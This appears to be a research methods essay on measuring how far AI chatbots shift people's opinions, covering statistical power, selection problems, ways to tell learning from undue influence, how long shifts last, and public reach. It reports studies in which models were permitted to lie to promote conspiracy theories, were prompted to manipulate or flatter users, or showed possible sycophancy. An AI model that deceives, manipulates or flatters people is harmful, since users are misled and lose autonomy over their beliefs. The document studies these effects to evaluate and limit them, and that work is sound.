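The average effect of choice gives each of the four gaps a weight of one half, positive for self-chosen questions and negative for assigned ones. The variance uses the squares of these weights, so it is 4 × ¼ × 16σ²/N = 16σ²/N. The interaction gives the same four gaps weights of 1 or −1, so its variance is 4 × 16σ²/N = 64σ²/N. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect therefore takes four times the sample.

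For an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, an effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. With σ at 20 points, close to what the disclosure experiment found, the example requires:

| Comparison | Size in the example | Variance | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant, averaged over all four cells | 13 | 4σ²/N | 75 |
| Self-chosen and weak against assigned and firm | 17 | 32σ²/N | 350 |
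| Choice, weak priors only | 9 | 32σ²/N | 1,240 |
| Choice, averaged over firm and weak priors | 6 | 16σ²/N | 1,400 |
| Choice × prior strength (the interaction) | 6 | 64σ²/N | 5,600 |

A few hundred people would therefore be enough to confirm the main claim if the true differences were this large, but not to find out whether choice played a part. If every difference were half as large, each sample would need to be four times as large. It makes sense to plan the study around the comparison of choice among people with weak priors, and to leave the interaction to a larger study. Dropping the groups with firm priors would halve the sample needed for that comparison, but the study would no longer test the main claim.

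These figures assume groups of equal size. When people choose their own group, the least popular choice determines how many people the test needs. Shi and colleagues wanted at least 64 people in each combination of choice and partner, and expected only a quarter to choose a human. Half of those would get each kind of partner, so they needed 64 / (0.25 × 0.5) = 512 people to tell their stories, plus 256 to listen.

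### How the test can go wrong

Letting people choose the question can change who is in each group without anyone noticing. Suppose researchers let half the participants bring a question, assign one to the rest, and then compare only those with weak priors. Perhaps 30 percent of the first half and 70 percent of the second qualify. The 30 percent are people who seek out subjects they know nothing about, and they may be more curious or more trusting than the 70 percent. Researchers can prevent this by measuring priors on both kinds of question before the draw, as in the two-by-two test. If the groups differ in age, education or trust in AI before they read anything, the comparison may have this problem.

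The way a choice of texts is introduced can change who picks which one. Leeper told some of 879 Americans that the renewable energy law was moving through Congress and would affect their bills, and told the others that it probably wouldn't affect them. When they could choose which text to read, 88 percent of the first group picked the one that matched their earlier opinion, compared with 63 percent of the second. The people who picked a given text were therefore a different mix in each group. Leeper also found hints that the texts' effects differed between the groups, but the estimates for people who preferred the critical text were too imprecise to settle that.

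Some participants will invent a question because the researcher asked for one. These questions belong with the assigned ones, and counting them as chosen dilutes any effect of choice. If choice really adds 9 points and 40 percent of the questions are invented, the measured effect will be about 5.4 points. Invented questions tend to resemble the example in the instructions, and people who invent them rarely ask a follow-up or turn down the ten cents. Paying people in full even if they have no question removes much of the temptation to invent one. The researcher can also check whether the effect of choice is larger among people who gave up money for the answer.

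Dropout is especially harmful here because interest in the question affects who stays. In the earlier example, forced exposure moved the 20 percent who were interested by 12 points and the rest by 2. If half of the uninterested people leave, the average among those who remain is

(0.2 × 12 + 0.4 × 2) / 0.6 = 5.3 points

instead of 4. The assigned group then looks more like the choosers, and the difference between them shrinks. Drawing the slant only after people have accepted their question at least keeps this kind of loss from differing between the two slants. Researchers should also ask for a final opinion from everyone who saw an answer, including people who stopped early.

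Excluding people after assignment can do the same damage as dropout. In the first of the two experiments on emotional support, the researchers removed about 21 percent of people assigned to a human conversation and 7 percent of those assigned to the AI, for reasons such as technical trouble or too few messages. They made the right check by repeating the analysis with everyone who had a conversation, and they report that the results didn't change substantially. Xue and colleagues lost a fifth of their 937 conversations, mostly because the links participants submitted didn't open. People who choose their own questions might withhold their most personal conversations, so running the chatbot inside the survey is safer than asking for links afterwards.

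The questions people choose can also be too different to average together. A ten-point shift on whether rent control helps tenants may mean something quite different from a ten-point shift on whether a stadium is worth its cost, and an average over 500 unrelated questions may not describe any of them. Dividing each shift by the spread of answers doesn't solve this, because the spread can differ between weak and firm opinions, which would make equal shifts look unequal.

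Because each question appears in both the chosen and the assigned row, the comparison doesn't depend on the units of any one scale. The researcher should sort the questions into a few broad types before seeing the results, then repeat the analysis with each type left out. If the effect of choice disappears without the housing questions, it came from those questions. The match rate provides another check because it means the same thing for every question. If choice has no effect on the match rate but a large effect on the 0–100 scale, a few badly built scales may be responsible, or people may have shifted their views without changing sides.

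## Judging what a measured shift means

Suppose a tenant with no view on rent control asks a chatbot whether the policy works and ends up 20 points more favourable to it. By Bayes' rule, a good answer should move somebody with a weak prior a long way, so a shift of that size need not be a sign of manipulation. But a misleading answer could move the tenant just as far, so the size alone doesn't show whether the tenant learned anything.

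In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), participants rate their belief about a topic in public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then either discuss it with a model for at least five turns or flip through information cards, and rate their belief again. The study calls the change "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because honest and manipulative parts of the conversation may both have contributed to it.

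Asking people whether they felt manipulated doesn't help much. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, telling people that the chatbot meant to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.7 points, but they rated it as more manipulative. A better test is to check what the AI wrote, what people know afterwards and what their new opinion depends on. Influence counts as undue here if it relies on false claims, on leaving out things the person would want to know, or on pressure unrelated to the question.

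### Separating learning from undue influence

The simplest way to judge a shift is to check whether the AI's claims were accurate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) gave several leading models permission to lie and had them argue for or against conspiracy theories. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative than did people who heard one argue against. Instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, so false claims probably accounted for much of that ability.

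An answer can also mislead by omission, like the search summaries Xu and colleagues tested, so raters should list the important facts it omits as well as its errors.

*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains why comparing people who happened to receive many false claims with people who received few can be misleading. Random assignment identifies the effect of giving someone a certain kind of chatbot, but the conversation that follows also depends on the person. Someone who keeps asking for more evidence will get more claims, true and false, and may be unusually easy or hard to persuade. To measure what false claims do, researchers have to randomise whether the chatbot is instructed to be accurate.

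A quiz before and after the conversation can show whether people learned anything, provided it covers both sides. If the tenant can afterwards name four facts for rent control and none against it, the tenant has learned something, but from a slanted source. Researchers should also measure confidence separately, because people can become surer without becoming better informed. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) scores changes both in what people know and in how confident they are that they understand the issue, using conversations about issues such as unemployment and air quality in the United States and India.

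Another test is whether an answer with the opposite slant would have moved people as far the other way. Let N be the average opinion of people who get no answer, A the average after an answer that leans for rent control, and B the average after one that leans against it. The shift produced by the favourable answer, A − N, then has two parts:

common part = (A + B) / 2 − N,

directional part = (A − B) / 2.

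The common part is what happens whichever way the answer leans. The directional part depends on the slant. In both of these invented cases, an experiment that tested only the favourable answer would report a shift of 20 points:

| | No answer (N) | Leans for (A) | Leans against (B) | Common part | Directional part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly learning | 50 | 70 | 66 | 18 | 2 |
| Mostly slant | 50 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

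In the top row, people become more favourable to rent control almost regardless of which way the AI's answer leans, presumably because both answers contain the same strong evidence. In the bottom row, whoever sets the slant decides what people end up believing. The split measures learning imperfectly, because two answers that lean in opposite directions can share a mistake, which then counts toward the common part.

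Finally, researchers can show people the other side and ask whether they still hold their new opinion. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, few people changed their minds after learning which titles were sponsored. Among those who had talked to a persuading chatbot, the number who wanted to keep their book fell by only about a seventh, though the stakes were low.

People may judge advice more harshly once they know how the AI produced it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics. Among participants who hadn't used the interface, ratings of the advice's accuracy fell from 4.9 to 3.9 after the debriefing, and ratings of its bias rose by about as much. However, someone can decide that the advice was biased and still keep the opinion they formed from it.

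A debriefing can also overcorrect, because people who hear that the chatbot was trying to manipulate them may reject its true claims along with the misleading ones. A fairer test gives everyone the same two-sided text at the end, including people who never talked to the chatbot. Any difference between people who got a slanted answer and people who read only that text is then the influence that remained after they read both sides.

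### Comparing AI with public deliberation

These tests show what an opinion depends on, but not whether the AI moved people in a reasonable direction. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares AI influence with deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the proposals in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the survey again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

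The benchmark uses 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals include ranked choice voting, new nuclear plants and a cash grant of $1,000 a month for every adult. The researchers randomly assigned each of 4,088 Americans a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed the topic with the AI, which had few instructions beyond acting as a discussion partner, and the rest chatted with it about travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in support with the change in the original poll.

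Proposals that gained support through deliberation also tended to gain support through conversations with AI. The association was statistically significant for proposals on American policy (p = 0.02) and on how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). There was no clear association among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the topic was probably responsible. This is encouraging evidence that ordinary AI answers move people in broadly the same direction as careful discussion does.

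But an AI's effects can correlate with those of deliberation even if the AI has a slant. Suppose deliberation changed support for four proposals by −1, 0, 1 and 2 points, and an AI changed it by 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is perfect, yet the AI's change was 2 points higher on every proposal, and the AI raised support for one that deliberation had made less popular. If the proposals all lean the same way politically, a slant in that direction could go unnoticed. The benchmark would be more informative if it also reported the average difference between the two sets of changes.

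Hewitt and colleagues also report how far individuals moved, regardless of direction. The average was 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for American policy and 1.30 for chatbot policy. Most people have probably thought less about which sources a chatbot should cite than about taxes, so the difference fits the idea that weaker opinions move further. But weaker opinions also produce noisier answers, which could explain the difference too. Subtracting the movement among people who talked about travel would help separate these explanations.

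The deliberative polls reduced the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it almost unchanged (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, but they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that people in the polls met members of the other party, while people in the AI study talked only to a chatbot.

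The choice of experts and the writing of the briefing materials can bias this standard. Polls also become outdated, which is why the researchers left out immigration. An AI's answers may even reflect something that the citizens and experts missed, in which case a different result would be an improvement. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls.

### What people learn from chatbots

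Experiments on political knowledge show more directly whether people learn from chatbots, and one of them covered the tenant's question. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, studied about 1,460 California voters before the November 2024 vote. The researchers assigned each person one of three ballot measures, including one that would have let local governments expand rent control. Half of the participants could read the official voter guide on a web page, and the other half could question a chatbot that answered from the same guide.

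The chatbot group was 18 percent more accurate on in-depth questions, though no better on basic ones. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. Participants had said beforehand what they needed to know to decide how to vote. When they could look into one of these points, the chatbot group spent 80 percent longer on it. The chatbot had no clear effect on which way people voted, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

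This suggests that a chatbot can help people learn about a vote without pushing them strongly to one side, at least when it has a balanced source. But a week later, the two groups did equally well on a quiz they had to take without the guide or the chatbot. The experiment also can't show how the guide itself affected people's opinions, because both groups had it.

Most people don't restrict their chatbot to an official guide. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, had 1,147 British residents research two of four topics, such as immigration or climate change, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, compared with topics they hadn't researched. In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated benefit of research was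 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02.

The researchers conclude that the two methods work equally well, but to establish that, the 95 percent interval around the difference should lie inside the range they had defined as too small to matter. The interval runs from −0.09 to 0.13 and extends beyond that range on both sides. The result is compatible with chatbots teaching people anywhere from about a third less than search does to about half more. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, also found little difference in how much people learned from ChatGPT and Google in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. Together, the studies make a large disadvantage for chatbots unlikely.

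Doing research also made people's political views more progressive in the British experiment, by about the same amount with a chatbot as with a search engine. Participants may have learned facts that favour progressive policies, or both kinds of source may lean progressive. Comparing a chatbot with a search engine can't distinguish these explanations, because it only measures how their effects differ.

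In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic and found no clear difference from the standard version. The persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side. The reported estimate compares it with the standard version rather than comparing the two sides, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the many experiments in which persuasive prompts worked. It is fairly good evidence that such prompts don't reduce people's knowledge on average, but much weaker evidence that they don't influence opinions.

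### How long the shift lasts

A shift in opinion can matter in an election only if some of it lasts until people vote. Evidence on how much lasts varies, partly because researchers measure persistence differently. In their 2025 framework study, Chen and colleagues tested chatbot arguments for giving illegal immigrants in-state tuition. After five weeks, 57 percent of the effect remained when measured by an average of three questions about immigrants and college costs. The effect on the share of people who supported the tuition policy itself fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so less than 40 percent remained.

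One of the longest follow-ups is in Sheen's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*. Sheen had GPT-3.5 argue that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. The chatbot used one of four kinds of argument, such as a story or an appeal to the good of society, while a control group wrote a short paragraph about their own view. The study started with 632 people, and 350 remained after 18 weeks.

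The chatbot initially moved people by about 0.57 points on a nine-point scale, or 7 points on a 0–100 scale. The thesis reports that a change was still present after 18 weeks, on the grounds that people who had talked to the chatbot were still more favourable than at the start. But the difference from the control group was no longer statistically significant at 7 weeks (p = 0.20) or 18 weeks (p = 0.15). At 18 weeks the difference was about 4.5 points on the 0–100 scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −2 to 11, so the effect could have disappeared completely or not faded at all.

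Sheen's second experiment added free trade as a topic, on the assumption that people would have firmer opinions about it than about kidney markets, and followed 867 people for one week. GPT-4o shifted views on both topics, and views on kidney markets were not clearly easier to shift. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people shift more when their prior opinions are weak. The sample was too small to rule out a difference of more than half the average shift, and average opinions on the two topics were far apart from the start. Participants had also rated how much they had thought about their topic, so a better test would compare people who had given the same topic different amounts of thought.

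People don't necessarily remember why they changed their minds. A week after the conversation, Sheen asked participants to write down one of the arguments they had heard. How accurately they remembered it had essentially no correlation with how far their opinion had moved (r = −0.01). This counts against the theory that opinions last because people remember the reasons for them. It also means that a lasting change of opinion isn't a sign of learning, since people can keep an opinion after forgetting the facts behind it.

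Repeated conversations could matter more than the durability of any single one. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, note that researchers generally assume that the effects of partisan media fade and that repeated exposure makes them accumulate. If each conversation adds s points and a share r of the existing effect survives until the next one, the total after many conversations approaches

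s / (1 − r).

If each conversation shifts opinion by 10 points and 40 percent of the shift survives from month to month, monthly conversations would eventually produce a shift of about 17 points. This calculation assumes that the tenth conversation adds as much as the first, which is unlikely once the AI has used its best arguments. An experiment with a single conversation can't show how quickly the effect of each additional conversation shrinks.

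### Opinions and actions

Even a lasting change of opinion may not change what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a website. People who talked to the persuading AI were more likely to sign than a control group, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

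The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed the most opinions also produced the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. These are correlations across versions of the AI, so they don't mean that a person's opinion is unrelated to whether that person signs. They are also very uncertain. With only eight strategies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

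There is better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. The strategy that relied on facts about the issue was the most effective of the eight at changing opinions and the least effective at getting signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. In both experiments, the versions that people said taught them more also changed their opinions more, but did not get more signatures.

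The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support a petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. This suggests that a large shift in opinion may lead to little action by someone with a weak prior. The tenant may become 20 points more favourable to rent control and still not vote, while a convinced supporter may vote because of a chatbot that didn't change their opinion. A benchmark that measures only opinions would record a large influence on the tenant and none on the supporter.

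Signing a petition in a paid survey takes little effort, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for voting. If the tenant was going to vote anyway, a change of opinion could be enough to change how they vote.

### From one conversation to the whole public

So far, the shift has been an average among people who had the conversation. The effect on the public also depends on how many people have it:

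average shift across the public = share of people who have the conversation × average shift among them.

If a campaign's chatbot moves its users 3 points but only 1 percent of the public talks to it, the average shift across the public is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 points. If everyday answers move the people who ask by 10 points and 20 percent of the public asks, the average is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, or about 67 times as much. Most of the difference comes from reach, which is 20 times as large, while the effect per person is about three times as large.

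In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin argues that messages typically differ more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as ordinary content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones.

Chen and colleagues tested how hard it is to reach people with a political chatbot. Their advertisement on Meta's platforms offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9 percent) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If the conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points on those 73 people, the average effect across everyone who saw the advertisement would be about 0.04 points.

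Their cost comparison is less reliable. They assumed that an advertisement seen in everyday life has only 1 percent of the effect it has in a survey, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, but they didn't reduce the chatbot's effect at all. At the median expert estimate of 14 percent, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100, far less than chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overestimated the chatbot's effect.

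A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have to pay for their attention. In the survey by Luettgau and colleagues, as many as 13 percent of eligible British voters had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their vote before the 2024 general election. Even a slight slant in a widely used chatbot's answers could therefore have more total influence than a very persuasive campaign chatbot that few people use.

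Multiplying this reach by the average effect from an experiment with assigned questions can misstate the effect on the public, because the people who ask may be easier to influence than the rest. In the earlier example, people assigned to read an answer moved 4 points on average, but the 20 percent who would have chosen to read it moved 12. Multiplying 0.2 by 4 gives an average shift of 0.8 points across the public, but the true figure is 0.2 times 12, or 2.4. If the people who ask have firmer opinions than others, the calculation overstates the shift instead.

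The direction of each AI's slant also matters. Suppose 20 percent of the public asks about rent control, half of them using an AI that moves them 10 points toward it and half using one that moves them 10 points away. The average shift across the public is zero. If the same 20 percent all use AIs that move them 3 points in the same direction, the average shift is 0.6 points. A small slant that all AIs share can therefore change public opinion more than large slants in opposite directions. But people whose views moved 10 points because of the AI they happened to use were still unduly influenced, even if the result of a vote doesn't change.

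Unrelated slants tend to cancel out more as people use more AIs. If six equally popular AIs have unrelated slants that typically move people 5 points, the average shift will typically be about 5 / √6, or 2 points. If the AIs all share the same 5-point slant, the average shift stays at 5 points however many AIs there are. If most people use the same AI, the others do little to offset its slant. Slants offset each other only on the same question, so a left-leaning answer on rent control doesn't make up for a right-leaning one on school taxes.

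Today's models show some signs of leaning the same way. In *DeliberationBench*, the six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though people liked some much more than others. But this could also mean that people learned the same facts from each model, so it alone isn't evidence of a shared slant. To find out, researchers would have to compare each model's answers with a balanced answer to the same question.

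### What a benchmark should report

Before anyone applies a persuasion benchmark to everyday use, it should report the following.

1. Who chose the questions, how they chose them, and how strong people's opinions were beforehand. An average over assigned issues says little about the tenant if it doesn't show separate results for people with weak priors.
2. What the AI's instructions were, and how its answers leaned according to raters who hadn't seen them.
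3. The effect of answers leaning each way, compared with a balanced answer as well as with no answer, and with confidence intervals.
4. How many of the AI's claims were false, and which important facts it left out.
5. What people learned about each side of the question, and whether their confidence rose by more than their knowledge did.
6. Whether they stood by their new opinion after seeing the best case for the other side.
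7. The difference from the control group at least a month later, along with how many people had dropped out by then.
8. At least one action, with separate results for people who already supported it.
9. How freely people could leave. In the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, for example, everyone had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds.
10. An estimate of how many people would start such a conversation on their own, and whether the AIs they use lean the same way on that question.
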